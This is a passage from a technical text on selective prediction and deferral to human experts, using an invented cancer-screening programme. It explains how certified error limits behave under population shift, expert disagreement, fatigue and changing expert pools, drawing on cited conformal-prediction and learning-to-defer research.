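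A learner with a budget for trials can violate its limit if it counts failures only when they appear. In the earlier example, treating 100 patients in the usual way, 90 of them correctly, allowed 11 failed trials. Such a learner would count no failures for a year, and in that time it could try the new follow-up on all 1,040 patients. If every trial failed, only 90 of 1,140 patients, or 7.9%, would have received the right follow-up, while the limit requires 81%.

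The learner therefore has to count each trial against the budget as soon as it begins, assuming the lowest plausible reward, and correct the amount when the outcome arrives. During the first year, before any results arrive, it can use at most about one patient in ten for trials. This keeps the programme within its limit, but the learner collects evidence slowly.

A good outcome at one year may justify removing only part of the risk originally counted for a decision. If 10% of patients eventually have a failure and half of those failures appear within a year, a patient who is well at one year still has a 5.3% chance of a later failure. If the outcome is never seen, all of the risk originally counted has to stay.

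## Populations that change after certification

A certificate applies only to the population that supplied the calibration cases, even if an operator sees every outcome. A valid limit may stop holding when patients get older, a clinic buys a new scanner or a disease spreads. The people who take the deferred cases can change too, but this section is about changes in the cases themselves.

### What can change

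Write $X$ for a case and $Y$ for its outcome. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes:

- In covariate shift, the mix of cases $P(X)$ changes, but a given scan is as likely as before to show cancer.
- In label shift, the frequency of outcomes $P(Y)$ changes. Cancer becomes more common, for example, but looks the same on a scan.
- In concept shift, the relation between case and outcome changes, so the same scan now means something different.

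In the invented screening programme, keeping groups A and B gives a selective risk of 2.5%. If B becomes three times as common as A, selective risk rises to 25% × 1% + 75% × 4%, or 3.25%. If the mix stays the same but the model's error rate on A rises to 4%, selective risk is 4%. A certified limit of 3.6% would still hold after the change in mix, but not after the rise in the error rate on A.

Label shift also alters the probabilities used in Chow's rule. Suppose cancer rises from 1% to 5% of patients. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cancer for a scan that was previously at 5% rises to about 22%. With $c = 0.10$, the system should abstain on that scan, but a model trained on the old frequencies will still answer "no disease".

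Real population changes rarely fit a single definition of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They add that many shifts are harmless. If A became three times as common as B, the programme's selective risk would fall to 1.75%.

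### Reweighting the calibration cases

When only the mix of groups changes, the old calibration cases are still informative but come in the wrong proportions. If group A falls from half of the kept scans to a quarter, each old scan from A should count as 0.5 scans and each one from B as 1.5. The programme's calibration data had 5 errors on 500 scans from A and 20 on 500 from B, so the corrected estimate is (5 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5)/1,000, or 3.25%. Weighting can't correct for a change within group A, because the old scans from A still have an error rate of 1%.

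Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, build such weights into conformal prediction. Their model predicts a number and adds a margin, so that the resulting interval contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Each calibration case has a score, the distance between the prediction and the true value. Normally every score counts equally. Here, a case $x_i$ counts in proportion to $w(x_i)$, which is how common such cases are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. For a new case $x$, the share of calibration case $i$ is

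$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)+w(x)} .$$

The new case gets the remaining share, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The margin is the smallest value that covers a share $1-\alpha$ of the weighted scores. If the new case's own share exceeds $\alpha$, no finite margin is large enough, so the method in effect abstains. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 1,000 calibration cases whose weights average 1, it abstains on any case more than about 53 times as common in the new population as in the old.

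The method needs no new outcomes, but the relation between case and outcome must stay the same, and every kind of new case must be one that could have appeared in the calibration data. The operator must also know the ratio $w$ or estimate it accurately from a large set of new, unlabelled cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target of 90%. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighted intervals brought this back to 90.8%, but the researchers had created the shift themselves and used the exact weights. The results also varied more from trial to trial, because uneven weights reduce the amount of usable data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

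$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the programme's 1,000 scans have an effective sample size of 800. If a group grew from 1% of the cases to 90%, the effective sample size would be only about 12.

Reweighting can also correct for label shift if the operator can estimate the new label frequencies. Suppose the model flags 80% of cancers and 1% of healthy patients. At a cancer rate of 1%, it flags 1.79% of patients. If the flagged share rises to 4.95% and cancers look the same as before, the cancer rate must now be 5%.

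A clinic that adopts another hospital's model may have a different mix of patients, and the hospital may have recorded outcomes only after certain decisions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. On intensive-care records, their estimates of the model's risk in the new setting were closer to the truth than estimates from methods that corrected for only one. Ulichney and Coston assume that the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing.

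### When the new cases lie outside the old range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. The hardest shifts included concrete older than any tested specimen, a new kind of engine fault, and an air-quality sensor left running from autumn into winter.

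Without a shift, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under the hard shifts, the 11 methods that always gave an interval covered between 40% and 75% of the true values on average. Tuning a method on the old data didn't help, because gains on that data did not predict gains under hard shift.

The twelfth method used weights like those of Tibshirani and colleagues. Its intervals contained close to 95% of the true values for the points it answered, but under hard shift it abstained on 85% of all points on average. Exact weights led to as many abstentions as estimated ones, so the abstentions were caused by a lack of comparable calibration cases. On the concrete data, however, its intervals contained only 67% of the true values for the few points it answered.

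Frequent abstention is a reasonable response to cases unlike any in the calibration data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) argues that any guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or abstaining on some cases. The results show that abstaining on unfamiliar cases can still leave wrong answers, because the weights contain no information about whether the relation between case and outcome has changed.

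### Gradual drift of an unknown kind

An operator may know that the population is drifting without knowing how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that the operator fixes in advance, usually with more weight on recent cases. They prove that the probability of missing the true value is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

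Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the data before and after swapping calibration case $i$ with the new case. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under exchangeability, every $d_i$ is zero and the usual guarantee holds for any weights. If the cases are independent, $d_i$ is at most twice the total variation distance between the populations the two cases came from.

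If the population moves by at most 0.0001 with each case, the bound adds 10 percentage points to $\alpha$ for 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases. Weighting each case 0.99 times as much as the one after it reduces this addition to about 2 points, but it also reduces the effective sample size to about 200.

The bound covers every kind of shift, including a changed relation between case and outcome. However, nobody observes the distances $d_i$, so an operator who relies on the bound assumes that recent cases resemble the next one. The operator also needs recent outcomes. If outcomes take a year to arrive and the programme reads 10,000 scans in that time, the newest calibration case is 10,000 scans old, and the same rate of drift could make even that case useless.

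*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to other losses, but Yu and Liu note that it does not cover selective risk. They do not claim that their own certificate remains valid under shift.

### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Another approach corrects the threshold after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with a target miss rate $\alpha$ for sets of possible answers. They replace it in the calculation with a working value $\alpha_t$, which they update by

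$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ stops falling. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ comes down again. The sum of all the adjustments therefore stays bounded, which gives

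$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the observed miss rate is guaranteed to be within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

A guarantee on the long-run average miss rate does not limit the miss rate for any one patient. A method that returned every possible answer for nine patients in ten and an empty set for the tenth would meet a 10% target exactly. The guarantee also averages over all cases, including those the system defers, so the error rate can be higher among the cases it answers. Suppose a system answers only when its set contains a single label, which happens in 20% of cases. If all the misses fall in those cases, half of its answers are wrong even though the overall miss rate is 10%.

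Gibbs and Candès applied the method to daily stock volatility. A fixed threshold failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed about as close to its target as random variation allows. But traders learn each day's volatility by the next day. In the screening programme, outcomes arrive a year late, so the model would read 10,000 scans before the first correction.

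Later versions adapt better but still rely on observed misses. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds over shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past prediction errors but keeps the same update rule for $\alpha_t$.

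### Raising an alarm

An operator can also leave the threshold alone and watch for signs that the risk has risen. Ordinary tests are unsuitable for this because repeating them makes a false alarm increasingly likely. If the programme tests each week's scans separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in fifty weeks is about 92%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They compute an upper bound $U$ on the original risk from the calibration data. As new outcomes arrive, they update a lower bound $L_t$ on the current risk, using a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold together with a stated probability. The alarm goes off when

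$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. If the risk has not risen by more than that, the probability of an alarm at any time is at most $\delta$.

The margins make the test less sensitive to small changes. With 25 errors on 1,000 kept calibration scans, $U$ is about 3.5%. If the programme tolerates an increase of one percentage point, the alarm is triggered only when $L_t$ exceeds 4.5%, so a rise in the true risk from 2.5% to 4% would probably never trigger it. The programme could instead compare $L_t$ with a fixed limit.

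When the population keeps drifting, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If the model errs on 2.5% of scans for nine months and on 10% for the next three, the average for the year is only 4.4%. Starting new tests at regular intervals makes recent changes easier to detect but causes more false alarms.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that, of three distortions, only shifting the image sideways consistently harmed the classifier. A sideways shift hardly affects a person's ability to read a digit, so someone judging by eye might have flagged one of the other two distortions instead.

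Their method can work when outcomes are known for only some cases or arrive late, though late outcomes delay the alarm. Other alarms use no outcomes. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare how often a language model chose each label in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequency that detectors based on confidence or on the input text missed. It can't detect a change that affects only the relation between case and outcome, because the inputs and the model's answers look the same as before.

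| Method | Changes it can handle | New outcomes it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio weights (Tibshirani and colleagues) | A new mix of cases | None | The usual limit, if the ratio is right |
| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | Any slow change | Recent ones | The usual limit plus an unknown penalty |
| Adaptive threshold (Gibbs and Candès) | Any | One after every case, promptly | The long-run miss rate |
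| Risk alarm (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Any harmful change | Some, possibly late | Few false alarms |
| Predicted-label test (Saeed and colleagues) | New outcome frequencies | None | Few false alarms |

### Certified thresholds on shifted data

Saeed and colleagues also measured how well certified thresholds work after a shift in the data. Their language models chose among fixed options and had up to about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The test data included new topics, rarer classes, requests that no option fitted, and reworded options. They set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing, with a 10% limit on selective risk and $\delta = 10\%$.

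| Rule for abstaining | Tests that broke the 10% limit, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Learned risk score | 3 to 5 |
| Highest probability | 5 to 15 |
| Conformal sets, answering only when one option remains | 9 to 14 |

The learned score combined several signs of uncertainty, and the researchers trained it partly on two other shifted datasets. This seems to have made it more robust, though it still exceeded the limit somewhat more often than the 10% that $\delta$ would allow without a shift. The conformal sets come with a different guarantee, so their failures are less surprising. Choosing a threshold by an input's distance from the familiar data changed little. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has never encountered.

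Small changes in how a model is used can matter as much as new topics. Salem and colleagues calibrated a language model's abstention threshold with one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate on answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating the threshold with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67% to 36%.

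Recalibration cannot certify anything without enough new labels. When Salem and colleagues moved another model to a different set of questions, 25 labelled examples were too few for it to answer any of them, because a 10% error limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 answers without an error. With 50 examples the model could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500, 70%.

### Groups within the population

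Subgroups pose the same problem even if the population doesn't change, because a limit on the average risk across groups A and B may not hold for B alone.

Abstention can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five image and text datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. In one, the model detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

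The model often makes such errors with high confidence, so a confidence threshold doesn't remove them. Suppose the model is right about 50 of 100 patients without a tube, but has high confidence in only 20 of its right answers and in 40 of its wrong ones. If it keeps only the high-confidence answers, its accuracy on these patients falls from 50% to 33%. Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the distribution of confidence, a group's accuracy before any abstention determines whether abstention helps or harms that group. For example, if the distribution is bell-shaped, abstention harms groups on which the model is right less than half the time.

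On sentence pairs, reducing overall coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Training the model to be about equally accurate on every group largely solved the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy for each group. This training requires group labels, which many organisations don't have.

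An operator who knows the groups can certify each one separately, as Salem and colleagues did with questions grouped by difficulty. In their method, a question that fails its group's threshold can still pass a broader one. The broader threshold applies only to questions that failed the first, which tend to be harder, so the researchers calibrate it on such questions. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds.

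| Model | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% |

For Qwen3-4B, the Bonferroni correction accounts for about 11 of the 37 points lost.

In return, separate thresholds make the limit less sensitive to the mix of questions. The single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials when hard questions rose from a third of the total to half. Some of those failures were due to ordinary sampling variation, since the same threshold broke the limit in 9% to 11% of trials without a shift. For Gemma-3-4B, separate thresholds reduced violations only from 15% of trials to 11%.

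Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have produced the effect artificially, so they repeated the test with difficulty ratings from another model. The single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds. But separate thresholds protect only the groups that the operator has defined, and an unlisted group, such as patients without a chest tube, can still have a much higher error rate.

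### Shifts that the system causes

A system can also change its own population. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary covariate shift, where the new population does not depend on the calibration data, from feedback covariate shift, where it does. A laboratory model that uses past results to choose the next experiment causes feedback covariate shift. The laboratory can calculate the weights exactly if it knows the model's probability of choosing each experiment, as in conformal policy control.

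People's reactions to a system have no such known probabilities. Suppose a bank's model approves 1,000 loans automatically, and 2% of the borrowers default. Brokers notice that applicants who report long employment get an instant answer. Another 500 people exaggerate their employment, and 10% of them default. The default rate among approved loans rises from 2% to 4.7%. If the new applications look like the old ones, all the weights remain 1 and the reweighted estimate stays at 2%. The relation between application and outcome has changed, and the bank can discover this only from new outcomes.

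The choice of which cases to keep also affects what the organisation records. If the programme keeps groups A and B, the radiologists read only C and D. The model would err on 18.5% of those scans, but that rate does not indicate how often it errs on the scans the programme keeps. The error rate on group A could rise from 1% to 4% without appearing in the radiologists' records. A model retrained on those records would learn only from the hard groups.

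The programme can have radiologists read a random sample of the kept scans as well, but a small sample won't reveal a change of this size. In 100 scans, the expected number of errors would rise only from 2.5 to 4. In 1,000 it would rise from 25 to 40, which a test would usually detect if the radiologists' readings were correct. But reading 1,000 scans is a fifth of the work that the system was supposed to save.

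## Experts who disagree, tire or change

In the invented screening programme, radiologists label the calibration scans and also read the scans that the model defers. The methods described so far mostly assume that the labels are correct and that radiologists read a given kind of scan equally well at all times. Both assumptions can fail, because radiologists disagree and get tired.

### Labels made by vote

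Suppose five radiologists read a scan and three of them see cancer. If the clinic records the majority's answer as the truth, a model that answers "no disease" is wrong. It has a 60% chance of disagreeing with a reader chosen at random from the five. A model that answers "cancer" matches the majority label but has a 40% chance of disagreeing with a random reader.

The certified error depends on how the clinic combines the readings. Suppose the five readers agree on 900 of the programme's 1,000 kept calibration scans, and the model errs on 9 of those 900. The readers split three to two on the other 100, and the model matches the majority on all of them.

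| Label | Model's errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 9 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| One random reader per scan | about 49 | 4.9% | 6.2% |

With a limit of 6%, the model passes with the first kind of label and fails with the second, although its answers are the same.

Experts also score poorly on disputed scans when they are graded against each other's answers. If 60% of a large pool of radiologists see cancer on a scan, two radiologists chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A model that always gives the more common answer agrees with 60% of them, so it seems to beat the experts without having better information. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that even an expert can almost never score highly unless the reference answers are highly certain.

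### Which label to use

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, a dermatology case study, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) separate two sources of uncertainty in labels. Annotation uncertainty comes from unreliable readings, for example when a doctor overlooks a spot. Inherent uncertainty comes from limited information, for example when a photograph doesn't show enough to tell two skin conditions apart. They warn that evaluators who ignore this uncertainty may overestimate how well a system will perform in use.

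A majority vote helps with unreliable readings. If each of five readers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A perfect model would then appear to be wrong on 20% of scans when judged against one reader chosen at random, but on only 6% when judged against the majority.

A majority vote can't supply information that every reader lacks. If 60% of patients with identical scans have cancer, a majority label of "cancer" is wrong for the other 40% and hides those errors. Disagreement between readers doesn't reliably reveal them either, because all five radiologists may answer "cancer" as the more likely diagnosis, making an uncertain scan look certain. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really ‘True’?*, warn more generally against treating such labels as objective when the underlying knowledge is uncertain.

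If a clinic has no better test, it can use the full distribution of readings as the label. If three of five readers see cancer in a scan, its label is 60% "cancer", and the model's loss is the share of readers it contradicts. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so bounds for losses in that range still apply. As with any label taken from readings, the certificate limits only the model's disagreement with the readers.

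In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz and colleagues (2023) use label distributions to calibrate sets of possible diagnoses. Their Monte Carlo method draws several labels for each calibration case, so the disputed scan would count as "cancer" in about 60% of the draws. They tested it on skin conditions that experts often disagreed about. Sets calibrated on voted labels were meant to contain the experts' answers 72% of the time but fell short of this target by 10% on average, and the Monte Carlo method closed the gap. Labels drawn for the same scan are not independent, so using the ordinary binomial bound requires drawing only one label per scan.

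### Judging experts by their own votes

Disagreement also makes it harder to measure each radiologist's accuracy, which the deferral rule depends on. A majority-vote label that includes the radiologist's own reading inflates that radiologist's score. On scans so unclear that all five readers are guessing between two answers, each reader matches the majority 69% of the time. With three readers, the figure is 75%.

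An analyst can avoid this by comparing each radiologist only with the others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one of three dermatologists at a time and compares the models with that person. This requires each dermatologist's separate diagnoses, which were hard to recover from the public data. All three dermatologists had judged the images usable in 318 cases, but the researchers could separate their diagnoses in only 78. The dermatologists were less confident about those 78 cases than about the rest, so the test set was probably harder than average.

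### Asking for a second opinion

When radiologists disagree, a patient's result depends on who reads the scan. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained models to identify patients whose doctors are likely to disagree and who would benefit most from a second opinion.

Raghu and colleagues found that training a model to predict disagreement between doctors directly works better than using an ordinary classifier and treating a probability near 50% as a sign that they will disagree. They support this with a theoretical result and tests on a large medical imaging task.

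Inferring disagreement between experts from a classifier's uncertainty can give a different result from training a model to predict the disagreement directly. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical scans, but the doctors also see the patients' notes. The doctors all diagnose cancer in the first group and no disease in the second. A classifier given only the scans assigns every patient a 50% probability of cancer, which looks like maximum disagreement. A model trained on the disagreement itself would correctly predict that the doctors agree on every patient.

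RE-WORK's blog post about this work, *direct uncertainty prediction for medical second opinions*, describes a test on cases with an adjudicated grade, which was treated as the true answer. The models, especially the direct ones, were good at finding cases where a single doctor was likely to disagree with that grade.

Predicted disagreement is not enough to decide who should get a second opinion. Suppose two radiologists read each deferred scan and a third reads it only if they disagree. With independent mistakes and the programme's cost of 0.02 per reading, the chances of a right answer after costs are:

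| Group | Model | One radiologist | Two, and a third if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| C | 0.880 | 0.930 | 0.951 |
| D | 0.750 | 0.680 | 0.736 |

The second opinion is worth its cost in group C, where two radiologists disagree on about 10% of scans. In group D they disagree on 42% of scans, but the programme should still use the model's answer. A second opinion is worth less in every group if the radiologists tend to make the same mistakes.

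### Accuracy that changes during the day

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients would rise from about 173 to 283. Specificity leaves out patients with cancer, so these figures don't show whether the radiologists also missed more tumours.

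Large declines in accuracy may be unusual in easier work. Among the 2,571 people who labelled the CIFAR-10H images, Mou and colleagues found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

If the radiologists' error rate on group C rose from 5% to 14%, the programme's team error would rise from 8.75% to 11%, but its selective risk would not change.

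Mou and colleagues therefore let the expert's chance of being right depend on time. Their system defers case $x$ at time $t$ when

$$a_t(x)\ge m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is still the probability of the model's most likely answer. The programme would also subtract its fee from $a_t(x)$.

Suppose the radiologists are right on 98% of group C for the first three quarters of the day and on 86% for the last quarter, which averages 95%. After the fee, their scores are 0.96 and 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the model. A fixed rule defers all 2,500 scans, and the radiologists make 125 errors. A time-dependent rule assigns the last quarter to the model, which cuts total errors to about 112, and the radiologists read 625 fewer scans. Tracking fatigue helps only if it changes who should decide, so it would make no difference if the tired radiologists were still right on 91% of the scans, because both rules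 would then defer everything.

### Learning the pattern

Mou and colleagues built two versions of their system. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in a sequence of cases, such as the tenth scan of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases and takes as input whether the expert was right on the previous one. During training, the network receives this input for every case. In use, it receives the expert's result only when the system has deferred, and otherwise reuses the last result it received.

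Mou and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators chosen from the 18 with large declines. The table gives team accuracy over sequences of 50 images.

| Annotator's pattern | Standard deferral | Recurrent network | Same network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate at first, then a sharp decline | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
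| A brief lapse, then recovery | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| A late decline, then partial recovery | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

The recurrent network gained 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over standard deferral, and the simpler version did about as well. Nearly all the gain came from learning the pattern in advance, since feedback on the expert's recent answers added at most 0.36 points. For the first annotator, the gain from feedback fell to 0.15 points when feedback arrived only every ten images.

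The simulated experts followed the same curve in training and testing, which makes the task easier than tracking a real person. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 0.8 to 3.8 points. But the replay had only 200 answers per annotator, and the smallest gain could have been chance.

The researchers also tested changes absent from training. When they lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five images, the recurrent network's advantage during the dip shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for the first annotator and from 0.9 to 0.15 for the third. In another test, the sequences ran ten images longer than in training, and the expert's accuracy was 10 points below its last value on the curve. The recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than standard deferral for the third annotator in this test. The simpler version, which reused its last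 deferral score, outperformed standard deferral in all the tests with longer sequences.

Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist reading chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset over a working week. They took the pattern of performance from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents. The residents' drafts became less similar to the final reports reviewed by senior staff as each workday went on, with a partial recovery around midday. With one model per weekday, the recurrent network raised average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the general pattern and from 0.774 to 0.806 for the emergency department pattern.

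These gains depend on exaggerated fatigue. When the researchers scaled the pattern to the range of accuracy measured for real CheXpert radiologists, the changes were too small to affect who should decide, so the method would probably have gained little. They therefore amplified the changes until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in the general pattern, in what they call a stress test.

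### Fatigue caused by deferral

If reading makes radiologists tired, each deferred scan lowers their accuracy on later ones. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model this directly. In their simulation, an expert who has already read $\rho$ cases in a session is right with probability

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\,(\rho/\rho_1)^2 & \rho\le\rho_1\\[4pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_2)}} & \rho>\rho_1. \end{cases}$$

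Accuracy rises from $w_0$ to $w_{\text{peak}}$ as the expert warms up over $\rho_1$ cases. It then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$, and half of the decline is over by case $\rho_2$. The parameter $k$ sets how steep the decline is. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%.

When an expert tires, the system has to account for the rest of the session before it defers. Suppose a radiologist is right on 98% of the first 20 scans they read and on 80% after that. Twenty easy scans arrive, on which the model is right 90% of the time, followed by 20 hard ones, on which it is right 70% of the time. If the system compared accuracies one scan at a time, it would defer all 40 and make 3.6 fewer errors on average than the model alone. If it deferred only the hard scans, it would make 5.6 fewer errors, and the radiologist would read half as many scans.

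Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find such a policy. The state is the current case and the number of cases the expert has read, and the reward is a correct answer. The operator sets a minimum and maximum share of cases to defer, and two multipliers enforce these limits, much like the surcharge for limited staff time. They report that their method is more accurate than earlier deferral methods at the same coverage on four image datasets with simulated experts.

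The system can count the cases it has deferred without waiting for outcomes, but this count doesn't measure fatigue from other causes, such as a bad night's sleep or work for another clinic. The simulation also resets the expert completely between sessions and allows no recovery during a session, so a system that relied on it would underrate a radiologist who had just taken a lunch break.

### Experts who come and go

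A new system may have no record of its experts, and the people on duty may change from day to day. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that learns while in use. It either answers each case itself or picks one of the available experts. It then learns whether that choice was right, but not what the other experts would have said.

The system usually takes the action with the highest score, but with probability $\gamma_t$ it picks an available action at random. In the main result, $\gamma_t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half, so it is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. The system then learns from the results by importance weighting.

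Random choices are a problem for a clinic, because the system can choose to give a diagnosis itself as well as to defer to a radiologist. With two possible diagnoses and three radiologists on duty, the system would choose at random for about 700 of the first 10,000 patients. About 280 of those patients would get a random diagnosis, and half of those diagnoses would be wrong. A clinic could restrict the random choices to the radiologists, but the proof relies on the system trying every action.

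Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret over $T$ cases grows at most as $T^{2/3}$, so a hundred times as many cases cut the bound on average regret per case by a factor of about 4.6. Regret is measured against the best fixed rule that scores each action by a weighted sum of recorded features. The proof assumes that some such rule is essentially ideal for every case. The rule can follow an expert's drift only if the features reveal it, as the time of day might.

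The paper also gives a faster rate, $\sqrt{T}$, but under a condition that hardly applies to useful deferral. Each label's score is its probability, and each available expert's score is 1 minus their expected cost. The best action must have nearly all of the total score, at least 99% for 10,000 cases. The labels' scores add up to 1, so an expert can never have more than half of the total. The condition therefore holds only when one label is almost certain and the available experts are nearly worthless. Dang and colleagues describe it as a theoretical low-noise condition and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

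In one experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics and gradually switched to the other two, while the set of available experts also changed. The experts were usually right about the articles they received, and the system's overall accuracy rose while their expertise was shifting.

The theory allows experts to change in almost any way over time, as long as the changes don't depend on the system's choices. This condition excludes the fatigue that Zhang and colleagues model. The theory also requires a consistent source of truth. If the labels are votes by the same radiologists whose accuracy is drifting, the system can't distinguish a decline in one radiologist from a decline in the others.

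### When the system stops asking

A system that estimates experts' accuracy from deferred cases can continue to underestimate them after they improve. Suppose the radiologists' accuracy on group C falls to 86% for a few months. The system's estimate falls too, and it stops deferring those scans. When the radiologists' accuracy returns to 98%, the system has no new deferred scans with which to update its estimate, so the model goes on making errors on 12% of group C when the radiologists would err on 2%. An overestimate gets corrected, because the system keeps deferring scans and collecting data on the radiologists' errors. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback.

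These checks cause little loss but take time. Suppose the programme resumes deferral if the radiologists are right on at least 39 of 40 randomly deferred scans. If their accuracy is back at 98%, they pass 81% of the time. If it is still 86%, they pass only 2% of the time, and the 40 readings cause a loss equivalent to 1.6 errors. But group C supplies only 50 scans a week, so deferring 5% of them would take 16 weeks to provide 40 readings, and their true outcomes might take another year. Random deferral can detect changes that last for months or years, but it is far too slow to detect fatigue over a morning.

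To account for daily fatigue, the programme could use data from many earlier days to learn how accuracy changes with the time since the shift began or the number of scans already read. It could also mix in scans with known answers, which would give feedback within minutes, provided the radiologists read them as they read real cases. Both methods create a record of when each person makes mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions. They also want experts to be able to override the system, because a model that takes over from a tired expert may be wrong.

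## What people do with the cases they are handed

Most evaluations of deferral use past records. The evaluator takes cases that both a model and a person have answered, applies the deferral rule, and counts the person's recorded errors on the cases the rule would hand over. In the invented screening programme, the radiologists' 5% error rate on group C is such a figure, recorded when they read every scan and had no model. Using it to calculate team error assumes that they would read the same scans just as well after being told that the model had declined to decide.

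### A test with 259 clinicians

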